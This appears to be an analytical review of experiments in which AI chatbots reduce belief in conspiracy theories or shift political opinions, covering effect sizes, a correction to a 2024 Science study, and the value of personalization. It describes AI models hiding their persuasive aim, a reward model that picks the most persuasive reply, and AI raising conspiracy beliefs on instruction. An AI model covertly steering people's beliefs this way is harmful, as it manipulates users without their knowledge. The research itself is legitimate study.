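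Three quarters of the way through the conversation, when it seemed to be making no progress, Dollman asked the AI for the single piece of evidence most damaging to the lab-leak theory. Its reply was the most convincing it had written so far. Dollman concluded that the AI was too reactive because it let the believer choose which evidence to discuss.

This suggests a possible drawback of argument-level tailoring. An AI that follows the believer from point to point may never get to its strongest argument, because the best answer to a person's reasons isn't always the best evidence against the belief. One conversation can't show how common this problem is. Dollman also chose a theory that is still in dispute, that the virus came from a laboratory. The prompt nonetheless described the belief as "epistemically fraught" and told the AI to argue against it. It didn't ask the AI to check first whether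 the theory might be true.

Of the visitors who completed a conversation on the site and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. These figures don't measure the AI's effect, because there was no control group and some visitors never believed the theory they entered. Most of the visitors were also highly educated and leaned Democratic. Most of the AI's messages had over 400 words, while most of the visitors' had fewer than 50, and many were as short as "ok" or "I'm not convinced". If participants in the study wrote as little, the AI was mainly tailoring its arguments to the reasons they had given before the conversation.

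### How far belief fell

The table gives the original results from 2024. The correction files keep the overall figure of about 20%.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief beyond the control group's | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Relative fall after a debunking dialogue | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Relative fall after a control conversation | 1.0% | 2.9% |

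The "20%" is a share of the starting belief, not 20 points on the scale. In Study 1, the average participant in the debunking group went from about 84 to about 66, which is still above the "uncertain" point of 50. After the dialogue, 27.4% of the debunking group were below 50, meaning they now doubted the theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most of the others in the debunking group kept believing, often with less confidence.

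The effect in Study 1 was 1.15 standard deviations, about seven times the 0.16 from earlier research. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because scores vary less in a sample of believers. The standard deviation here was only about 16.8/1.15 ≈ 14.6 points. If it had been 30 points, the same 16.8-point fall would have given an effect of 0.56. This is still much larger than 0.16, though many of the earlier studies tried something different, such as making people resistant to conspiracy theories before they encountered one.

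Asking people to write about their theory might have distorted the first rating. Study 1 allowed a check, because participants had rated 15 well-known theories before being asked for their own, and 303 people later described a theory that closely resembled one on the list. Their belief in the listed version fell 12.0 points more than the control group's, which is less than 16.8 but still substantial. Belief also fell 11.0 points in a third sample of 101 people from a survey panel with less attentive participants, although that sample had no control group.

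The researchers contacted participants in Study 1 again after 10 days and after two months. Both times, belief in the focal theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 32% of the debunking group did not return at two months. If all of them had gone back to their original belief and the others had kept the full 16.8-point drop, the average drop would be about 11 points. Even then, most of the effect would have lasted, which is unusual for a single conversation.

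### Who changed, and about what

The dialogues reduced belief in theories about the 2020 US presidential election by 10.6 points and in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8. Belief fell significantly for 11 of the 12 types of theory, and the effects did not differ significantly between types.

Age, race, gender, education and political orientation did not consistently predict who would change their mind, but people who trusted AI and institutions more changed more. A separate machine-learning analysis, which searched for subgroups with different responses, found that age was among the better predictors, and its estimated effects ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points. Even so, a participant's demographics alone would have given an AI little basis for predicting whether its argument would work.

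The effect was smaller for people who considered the theory important. Among those who gave it the highest rating for importance to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Among people who endorsed almost all of the 15 listed theories, belief in their own theory still fell by 9.1 points.

Belief also fell in theories the conversation hadn't covered. Participants' average rating of the other listed theories dropped by 3.1 points after a debunking dialogue and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories a person had believed at the start, ratings dropped by 9.4 points after a debunking dialogue and by 3.3 in the control group. The control group's drop is probably the usual drift of extreme scores toward the middle. Two months later, the gap between the groups on these theories was still 5.3 points.

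This spillover can't come from rebutting people's reasons for the other theories, since they hadn't given any. Participants may have become more skeptical of conspiracy theories in general, or they may have reasoned that if one of their theories was this weak, the others probably were too. They might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, although it would be odd for that to last two months. In Study 2, participants also became more willing to ignore or argue with people who held the focal theory and to unfollow accounts that promoted it. Their intention to join protests supporting it fell only slightly, and that drop could be due to chance.

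### True conspiracies and accurate claims

In Study 2, 1.2% of participants described a real conspiracy, such as MK-Ultra, a CIA program that experimented on people with drugs. The dialogue had no significant effect on their belief, and the estimated change was a rise of 6.5 points. But there were fewer than 20 of these participants, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so we can learn almost nothing from this result about how the AI treats true theories.

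The reported effect on true theories also differed significantly from the effect on the rest, by 20.6 points with an interval from 8.0 to 33.1. That interval is suspiciously narrow. When two groups are independent, the interval for the difference between their effects is normally at least as wide as the interval for the less certain effect.

More convincing evidence comes from comparing all the theories by plausibility, which GPT-4 Turbo rated on a five-point scale. Belief fell by 16.3 points for the least plausible theories and by a non-significant 5.5 points for those one step below "highly plausible". We would expect this if people respond to the quality of the evidence, since there is more to say against a weak theory. However, GPT-4 Turbo also argued against the theories, so it may have argued harder against those it rated as absurd.

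A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims from representative conversations on 11 topics and rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. The true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 2.3% (three divided by 128, a standard rule of thumb). At a dozen claims per conversation, that rate would put a false claim in nearly one conversation in four. The check makes it unlikely that GPT-4 Turbo persuaded people mainly with falsehoods. It doesn't establish that the AI gave a balanced account, which it wasn't instructed to do.

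### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned that others found it hard to reproduce some of the published numbers. They investigated and found that the analysis code had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that a mistake in merging files had added extra rows to the public dataset. They reported both errors to the journal, along with a corrected analysis.

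The accepted manuscript shows signs of the first problem. Its abstract gives 2,190 participants, but the samples in its methods section, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327. The gender counts for Study 2 add up to only 1,407, almost exactly the number left from 1,553 after removing the 9.4% of people who said the AI had summarized their theory inaccurately. The two figures probably differ because that exclusion was applied to only one of them.

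Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) posted the corrected files in *Data from*, the study's public archive, on September 29, 2026. After consistent screening, there are 748 participants in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. The main analyses use the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still includes the fall in belief of about 20%, its persistence for two months, and the effects on other theories and on behavioral intentions. The article had described calculating the headline confidence intervals with a method that allows for uneven variation between participants, but the original code used a simpler method, which the correction keeps.

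*Science* does not appear to have published a correction notice by early December 2026, though the researchers have prepared replacement supplementary materials. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points are best treated as approximate until the article includes the corrected estimates for each study.

Independent data are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the same team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The spliced rows and inconsistent screening in the original study can't have affected those experiments. The original study's errors seem to have mattered little for its conclusions, whereas the correction to the debate study removed the evidence for its main claim about personalization.

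### Do believers need their theories?

Eight minutes of argument changed conspiracy beliefs more than we would expect if psychological needs made them immune to evidence. The researchers conclude that many believers had never met good enough counterevidence. They also point out that the AI relied mostly on facts. When GPT-4 Turbo classified the strategies used in the conversations, it rated the use of evidence-based alternative explanations as extensive in 83% of them. The AI usually made moderate attempts to build rapport, and it tried to address psychological needs less often.

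This supports the evidence account less than it seems to. The classification shows what the AI did most, not what changed people's minds, and human raters did not check it systematically. Someone who favors the needs account could also argue that the conversation met a need. Believers are used to ridicule, but the AI listened patiently, took their evidence seriously and, in Dollman's case at least, began each reply with a compliment. Being treated this way may make people easier to persuade with facts.

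Some participants' statements fit the needs account well. One person found the theory that aliens had visited Area 51 compelling partly because they wanted to know that humans are not alone in the universe. Another was sure that powerful people had silenced the financier Jeffrey Epstein, but said that there was no evidence and that "it just makes sense". A dialogue seems to have no evidence to rebut in this case. The weaker effect among people who considered their theory most important also suggests that something besides evidence sustains some beliefs.

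Both accounts can be partly right. Needs could affect which theories attract people and how firmly they believe them, while evidence still sways many of them. The researchers allow some role for needs. Their sample doesn't rule out such a role either, because people who take paid online surveys may be less committed than those who attend meetings or organize around a theory, who might refuse to talk to the AI at all.

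*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, the later study of theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump, avoids the problem of entrenched beliefs without solving it. The first experiment took place within days of the shooting, when its 789 participants had had little time to make any explanation part of their identity. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, presents this timing as an advantage because a chatbot could reach people before a theory takes hold.

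Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could also raise belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to, so people who respond to evidence don't necessarily move toward the truth.

### What a neutral conversation controls for

People in the control group also wrote down a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, so the act of writing can't explain the difference between the groups. The AI disputed some of these people's preference for cats or dogs, while others chatted with it about firefighters or health care. The two sets of people did not differ significantly in how much they believed their theories afterward, so a disagreement with an AI is not enough by itself to reduce belief in a conspiracy theory.

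The study doesn't separate the effects of the debunking dialogue's other features. No group received a case against the theory that was written for someone else. The study also had no group in which the AI started without the participant's reasons and rating, so it doesn't measure how much having that information in advance mattered.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared talking with an AI to simply being told that a claim is wrong, a comparison the 2024 study lacked. Among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, some discussed their claim with an AI, some had a control dialogue, and some read a statement that the claim was incorrect. The AI reduced belief more than the statement did. But the statement contained no arguments, so this result doesn't show that the AI's arguments had to be tailored to each person.

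The AI dialogues came in two versions, one tailored to information and one to values, and their effects did not differ significantly. Both versions answered the participant's specific claim, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from appealing to values when the AI already answers the claim. Testing whether answering the claim matters requires a version that doesn't answer it, which Costello and colleagues included among the eight versions of the dialogue they tested in *Just the Facts*.

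## Experiments that change one feature of the conspiracy dialogues

In a debunking dialogue, the AI gives believers counterevidence, tailors it to the reasons they have stated, and lets them reply. The believers also know that they are talking to an AI. Any of these features might explain why belief falls, and later experiments have changed some of them separately. The dialogues no longer reduce belief when the AI has to argue without counterevidence, but they still do when people think they are talking to a human. None of the experiments isolates the effect of tailoring.

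### Persuasion without counterevidence

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4 in an experiment with 1,297 people. The main changes were:

| What the researchers changed | Did the dialogue still reduce belief? |
|---|---|
| They told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds | Yes |
| They asked participants to debate the AI | Yes |
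| The AI offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade | Yes |
| The AI kept its explanations short | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence | No |

The last version, in which the AI tried to persuade people without using facts, was the only one of the eight that did not reduce belief. Facts reduced belief even when the AI made no other attempt to persuade. The AI's arguments still reduced belief when people were told its aim.

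The conversations themselves supported the same conclusion. Reasoning was the only strategy the AI used that statistically accounted for the change in belief, and people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's evidence. This support is weaker than that from the failed version, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much reasoning each person received, and people can be wrong about what changed their minds.

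The researchers conclude that the dialogues work mainly through factual counterarguments that address people's specific reasons. Their experiment supports the claim that facts matter, but it doesn't test whether the facts have to address those reasons, because none of the changes in the table removes the tailoring while keeping the facts.

The election-fraud study, *Dialogues on Democracy*, separates facts from personal information more sharply. Its condition without arguments also used a chatbot, and the prompt included the participant's claim, their confidence in it and their written reasons, just as the debunking prompt did. But the instructions prohibited counterevidence, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason, and in the second of the two experiments they explicitly prohibited facts. In that experiment, people who discussed their claim with the debunking AI became 4.4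 points less certain of it than people who talked about cats and dogs (standard error 1.4). Those whose AI had the same personal information but could only contradict them did not become less certain (+0.2 points, standard error 1.1).

The result is less clear for a broader question, whether fraud changed the outcome of the 2020 election. In the sample the researchers specified in advance, agreement fell by 3.3 points after simple contradiction and by 2.8 after the debunking dialogue. In their main analysis, the effect of contradiction was smaller and not statistically significant. Some people may lower their rating a little on a general question just because someone tells them they are wrong, while still believing their own specific claim. The two conditions also used different models, GPT-4o for the contradiction and GPT-4 Turbo for the dialogue.

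In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues made a similar comparison with 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Some discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others chatted with it about working from home. A third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 points more than the warning (6.4 to 12.1). The warning alone therefore reduced belief by about 4 points more than the chat about working from home.

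The warning also helps with a common worry about these experiments, that participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Anyone who read it knew what the researchers thought of the belief, so if participants were only being polite, the warning should have worked about as well as the dialogue. The researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained after a month. Average belief in the debunking group went from 82.3 before the dialogue to 67.4 after it and 70.3 a month later, but belief in the control group had also declined by then.

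Evidence also seems to help political chatbots persuade people. Scientific American reported that bots promoting a US presidential candidate were less persuasive when they did not use it.

### Asking for reasons instead of rebutting them

An AI can also ask questions instead of presenting facts. Street epistemology is a conversational method in which one person asks another how they came to a belief and how reliable that way of forming beliefs is, without disputing the belief. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot based on this method. It asked believers for their reasons, then for their doubts, and presented no facts. Two other groups did not talk to an AI; one wrote down their reasons and the other wrote down their doubts.

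Belief fell significantly in all three groups, and no two groups differed significantly. The experiment had no group that simply rated its belief twice, so these results don't necessarily contradict the finding that persuasion fails without counterevidence. The researchers had selected theories that participants rated at 6 or more out of 10, so some of the drop was probably the usual drift of high scores toward the middle. This drift would explain why even people who listed reasons *for* their theory believed it less afterward, and why ratings fell about as much for a harmless statement such as "spicy food is good for the metabolism."

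Reflecting on a belief by writing down one's reasons for it may still weaken it. The standard debunking experiments would not detect this effect, because their participants write down their reasons before the first rating. But the chatbot was not clearly more effective than a blank text box, and none of the three tasks had a significant effect among the people most inclined to believe in conspiracies generally.

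*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a University of Maryland master's thesis, found almost no change in belief even though its chatbot did use counterevidence. The 25 participants had supported Donald Trump in 2020 and believed that fraud had affected the result. Fifteen discussed the election with ChatGPT for three rounds, and ten discussed the best genre of music. The median change was zero in both groups, and average confidence in the election group went from 81.7% to 81.9%.

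Conway concludes that brief factual rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs tied to partisan identity. The sample is too small for that. Individual changes in the election group had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average change is

$$0.2\pm 2.145\times\frac{14.5}{\sqrt{15}}\approx 0.2\pm 8.0.$$

The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 8. The dialogue probably did not have an effect as large as the 10.6-point fall in the original study's conversations about the 2020 election, but it could have matched the 4.4 points in *Dialogues on Democracy*. The chatbot was also gentler than most. It presented counterevidence but was supposed to use open-ended questions and avoid directly challenging or invalidating participants' beliefs. Both this thesis and the larger election study suggest that belief in fraud claims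 is harder to reduce than belief in most conspiracy theories, perhaps because fraud claims matter more to people's political identity.

### Does it matter whether people think they are talking to an AI?

People might accept facts from an AI that they would reject from a person, because they see a machine as neutral or find it less embarrassing to concede to one. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 participants. Everyone had two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a human-like conversational style.

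Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief fell by about 10 points among people who had described a conspiracy theory, and by about 5 among those who had described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. In their comments at the end, 45% of people in the expert condition clearly believed the expert was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

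The label did matter when people discussed matters of opinion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies with Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. Many participants in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, or that an AI could not really hold an opinion.

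Two differences between the experiments, the topic and the human partner, might explain why their results differ. When to exercise is a matter of preference, so the outcome of that discussion may depend mostly on how hard people defend their preference. A believer in a conspiracy theory, by contrast, may have no good reply to unfamiliar counterevidence, whether it comes from an AI or a person. People may also argue less with an AI than with a fellow participant, but defer to an expert about as much as to an AI.

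Two further experiments help to judge these explanations:

| Experiment | Subject | Supposed human partner | Which label persuaded more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | An "expert" | No clear difference |
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion | Another participant | AI |
| Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* | False or unsupported political beliefs | An expert or a layperson | Human expert |
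| Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | A communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker | Human |

Goel found that people changed their beliefs more when they thought ChatGPT was a human expert, which fits the idea that expertise matters. The result from Ballot and colleagues does not fit that idea, because the human label was more effective even though none of the supposed humans was an authority on COVID-19. Relative to a neutral chat, belief fell by 13.8 points with the human label and 7.9 with the AI label. The amount participants said they had argued back in their heads did not differ clearly between the two labels. However, they saw the "AI" as less neutral than the "human", and this difference statistically accounted for much of the human label's advantage.

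That advantage may be exaggerated. The researchers excluded 87 people in the human-label condition who doubted that their partner was human, leaving 182. The excluded people might also have been more skeptical of the arguments. If their belief had fallen only as much as it did under the AI label, including them would shrink the human label's advantage from 5.9 points to about 4. If their belief hadn't fallen at all, the advantage would be about 1.7 points.

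Attitudes to AI may also explain some of the disagreement. Ballot and colleagues, who recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, suggest that the public has become warier of chatbots, especially on health. By contrast, Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu in which participants were more open to opposing messages from an AI because they considered it better informed and less biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who were led to see the model as biased were less likely to call it persuasive ($d=-0.31$) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general. So the label can help or hurt depending on what people think of AI. The dialogues do not need a particular label to work, because AI reduced false beliefs in these experiments under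 both kinds.

If people argue less with an AI, they put up less resistance but also reveal fewer objections for it to answer, which could make it harder to tailor arguments to them. This should be less of a problem in the conspiracy dialogues, where the AI receives the believer's reasons before the conversation starts.

### A fact sheet in place of a conversation

The experiments on the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk come closest to removing the tailoring. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, some believers discussed their suspicions with an AI model, others read a fact sheet, and a third group had an unrelated conversation. In the Trump experiment, the model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the discussion lasted at least five rounds. The Trump fact sheet listed 15 pieces of information and cited news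 organizations from across the political spectrum, including Fox News and CNN. The main analysis covered the 472 of 789 participants who held a conspiratorial view of the Trump shooting, and 1,042 believers in the Kirk experiment.

| How much further belief fell after the debunking dialogue | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Than after an unrelated conversation | 6.95 points ($d=0.38$) | 7.48 points ($d=0.37$) |
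| Than after reading the fact sheet | 5.60 points ($d=0.32$) | 6.48 points ($d=0.35$) |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that the fact sheets reduced belief by only about 1 point, so most of the dialogue's effect came from something the sheets lacked.

But besides lacking tailoring and a chance to reply, the sheets only listed facts, while the AI also argued about what those facts implied. An analysis of the conversations found that after the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, Gemini relied less on facts and logic than GPT-4 had with older conspiracy theories. It put more emphasis on the limits of what anyone knew, asked more questions and more often advised people to rely on credible sources. It also argued that missing information is not evidence of a cover-up, an argument that a static text could make to everyone but that these sheets left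 out.

Conversations after the Trump shooting reduced belief about as much as those after the Kirk killing, about which more was known. Pointing out that a theory has no evidence behind it can apparently reduce belief too, so "counterevidence" should include this as well as new facts. This is consistent with the failed version in *Just the Facts*, because the AI in that version could not present a case against the theory.

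Uneven dropout weakens the comparison between the dialogue and the fact sheet in the Trump experiment. Thirty-two people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, while nobody dropped out while reading the sheet. The main analysis cautiously assumes that the dropouts had not changed their minds. If they instead differed from the other participants in the way least favorable to the dialogue, the statistical evidence is too weak to conclude that the dialogue worked better than the sheet.

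The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, when police found another gunman on Trump's property, people in the debunking group had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52). After the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

### Do the rebuttals have to fit the believer?

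The best argument for tailoring is that believers in one theory can have very different reasons, many of which a short fact sheet would miss. Rabb and colleagues counted the claims that participants made to support each antisemitic theory. Among the 112 people who discussed the "Great Replacement", the idea that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, only one claim came from more than twenty people, and 60% of the claims came from one person each. For the other theories, the share of claims made by only one person ranged from 31% to 53%.

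A long written rebuttal might miss less than 60% of what believers say, because the 60% figure probably counts each different claim once, however many people made it. Of the 35 most common Great Replacement claims, ten were each made by only one person, so the other 25 were made by at least two. If those 25 are the remaining 40%, people made about 62 different claims, and about 37 of them had only one supporter. Going by the researchers' counts, the 25 repeated claims came up at least 85 times, which is about 70% of all claims when repeats are included. Twenty-five good rebuttals could then answer most of what these believers said. Readers would still have to find the ones that applied to them, whereas an AI that has their reasons can choose for them. Tailoring might therefore help mainly by selecting from a fairly standard set of rebuttals.

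Adding trait matching to such a dialogue has not helped so far. *Dialogues on Democracy* tested a values version that added to the information version's prompt a summary of the participant's values and instructions to fit the arguments to them without making it obvious. Compared with simple contradiction, the information version reduced participants' certainty in their own claim by 4.1 points and the values version reduced it by 2.2 points. The difference between the two versions was not significant.

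Less is known about the effect of the exchange itself. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, belief fell 10 points after two rounds, so a long conversation isn't necessary. *Dialogues on Democracy* presented some of its AI conversations in a chat window and others as survey pages. It found no sign that the chat format made the arguments more effective, although the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a difference of several points. No experiment gave people rebuttals of their own reasons without letting them reply.

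In the Trump and Kirk experiments, the AI dialogues had an effect about 6 points larger than that of a fact sheet. The dialogues added tailoring, an exchange and more arguments, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from tailoring. A yoked control, in which people read rebuttals written for somebody else, could show this. Rabb and colleagues found a variety of claims, so it would be easy to pair believers who have different reasons.

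## Political conversations in which the AI knows the user's opinion and reasons

The debates between people and GPT-4 were too few to establish how much prior information helps an AI persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) used far more data. In about half of its persuasive conversations, the AI knew the participant's opinion on a political issue and their reasons for it. This knowledge made the AI 0.43 points more persuasive, a gain of about 5%.

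The researchers conclude that personalization adds less to an AI's persuasiveness than the model's training and instructions do. This conclusion applies to information the AI gets before the conversation, but may not apply to what it learns during the conversation.

### How the conversations worked

The researchers ran three studies with adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part; the published count of 76,977 participants includes some of them more than once. Each participant received one political proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public spaces, rated it on three scales from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. An AI, prompted not to reveal its aim, then tried to increase the participant's support for the proposal, whatever their initial rating. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still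 be paid, but the average conversation had seven exchanges and took nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again on the same three scales.

The studies covered 707 proposals and 19 language models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5, one of the largest at the time. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose the model, the persuasion strategy and whether the AI would have the participant's personal information.

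### Three ways to personalize

In Study 1, the AI's prompt included the participant's opinion score and written reasons, with an instruction to use them to tailor its replies. The AI received no demographic information, so it tailored its arguments to the participant's stated views.

Study 2 added fine-tuning, which trains a model further on selected examples so that it learns to imitate them. To choose the examples, the researchers predicted each earlier participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and their demographics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond this prediction. About half of the 9,270 training conversations included personal information, so the model could learn how successful conversations had used it.

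Studies 2 and 3 also used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from Study 1, for which they knew the participants' opinions before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones: the first exchange, the first two exchanges, and so on. This taught the reward model to judge a conversation at any point.
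3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive it would prove by the end. It also practiced predicting the participant's next reply, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made it less likely to memorize quirks of the training data.
4. About half of the training conversations came with the participant's opinion, reasons, age, gender, education, political views and trust in AI, as well as how certain they were and how much the issue mattered to them.
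5. In a live conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies to each message in Study 2 and 20 in Study 3. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the winner.

In symbols, the reply at turn $t$ was

$$r_t=\arg\max_{r\in\{r_1,\dots,r_k\}}\hat S(h_t,r,z),$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $z$ is the personal information and $\hat S$ is the predicted persuasive effect. For a random half of participants, $z$ was empty. But $h_t$ always contained everything the participant had said, so even an "unpersonalized" reward model could favor the reply that best answered a particular objection.

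### What the information was worth

The table shows the effect of personal information in each part of the experiments. "Open" models are ones the researchers trained for conversation themselves. "Developer" models, such as GPT-4o, are ones their developers had already trained for conversation.

| Study | Models | Training for persuasion | Effect of personal information (points) | 95% confidence interval |
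|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first chat | Open | None | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first chat | Developer | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second chat | Developer | None | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Open | None | +0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Open | Reward model | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Open | Both | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Developer | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
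| 2 | Developer | Reward model | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developer | None | +0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developer | Reward model | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

The overall figure of 0.43 points is an average weighted toward the more precise estimates. All eleven estimates are below 1 point, though several of their intervals extend beyond it.

The data give no good reason to prefer one method of personalizing to another. Personalization may seem to work better with a reward model than without one, but the eleven estimates are so imprecise that they would vary about this much even if the true effect were the same in every row. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of this variation, is about 10.0 for this table, and chance alone would give 10 on average.

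The table also allows a rough comparison of whether it helps the AI to know people's traits as well as their reasons. In Study 1, where the AI received only opinions and reasons, the three estimates average 0.36 points (0.06 to 0.66). In Studies 2 and 3, where it also received demographics and political affiliation, the average is 0.49 points (0.20 to 0.78). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the studies also used different models. Adding traits probably helped little, if at all.

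Without personal information, a conversation moved people 8.5 points on average. The extra 0.43 points is 0.43/8.5 ≈ 5% of that, and the confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 7.5%. A typical participant who started at 50 would finish at about 58.5 without personalization and 58.9 with it. Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a static message from it | 3.60 |
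| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a static message from it | 2.94 |
| A reward model, for open models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with information instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A reward model, for developer models | 0.63 |
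| Personal information in advance | 0.43 |

The article describes the conversations as 41% more persuasive than the static message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The figures for GPT-4o don't quite fit together, because the article also gives the static message an effect of 6.1 points, and the conversations' advantage of 2.94 points is 48% of that. Either way, conversing increased persuasion several times as much as having the information in advance. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

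### Does tailoring hardly matter?

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as evidence that different people respond to the same message in much the same way. But the AI without personal information also learned about people as they talked. Under seven of the eight persuasion strategies, every model was told to respond to the user's "specific statements and questions", whether or not it had information about the user in advance. One of the seven also included an instruction to rebut any counterarguments.

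The difference between the informed and uninformed AIs could understate the effect of tailoring, because the uninformed AI can learn the participant's reasons during the conversation. Suppose each message that responds to those reasons adds 0.43 points, and the participant reveals them in the first reply. Over seven messages, tailoring would add 7 × 0.43 ≈ 3.0 points for the informed AI and 6 × 0.43 ≈ 2.6 for the uninformed one. The experiment would find a difference of 0.43 points, even though tailoring accounted for about a third of the informed AI's total effect. It would find the same difference if tailoring helped only in the opening message, so the published comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

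The questionnaire asked people for their reasons "in detail", but they may have typed far less in the chat. If they rarely told the uninformed AI their reasons, a gain of 0.43 points would be real evidence that knowing those reasons is of little use. Someone could check this by measuring how much of each written explanation reappeared in the conversation, but the researchers keep the conversation logs private to protect participants.

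The static messages offer another way to test whether an uninformed AI catches up by learning about the user during a conversation. An AI that writes a single message can't do this, so if the explanation is right, prior information should help more in a static message than in a conversation. In Study 1, 1,503 people read a static message, and the AI had the opinion and reasons of about half of them. The researchers' estimate of 0.43 points excludes these readers. The test would also be weak, because with about 750 readers in each group, and opinions as varied as in the conversations, it would reliably detect only a gain of about 2.6 points or more.

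Two of the eight strategies focused on tailoring, and both persuaded less than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the AI drew out the participant's views with open questions before arguing, lowered persuasion by 1.53 points. Moral reframing, in which the AI asked about the participant's values and presented the proposal as an expression of them, lowered it by 0.78 points. These results are evidence against spending much of a conversation learning about someone, but they don't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the AI also offered fewer facts under these two strategies than under any other.

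### Election campaigns and microtargeted messages

Conversations about candidates have produced similarly weak evidence for personalization. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and a pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the models in the British studies did not reveal their aim.

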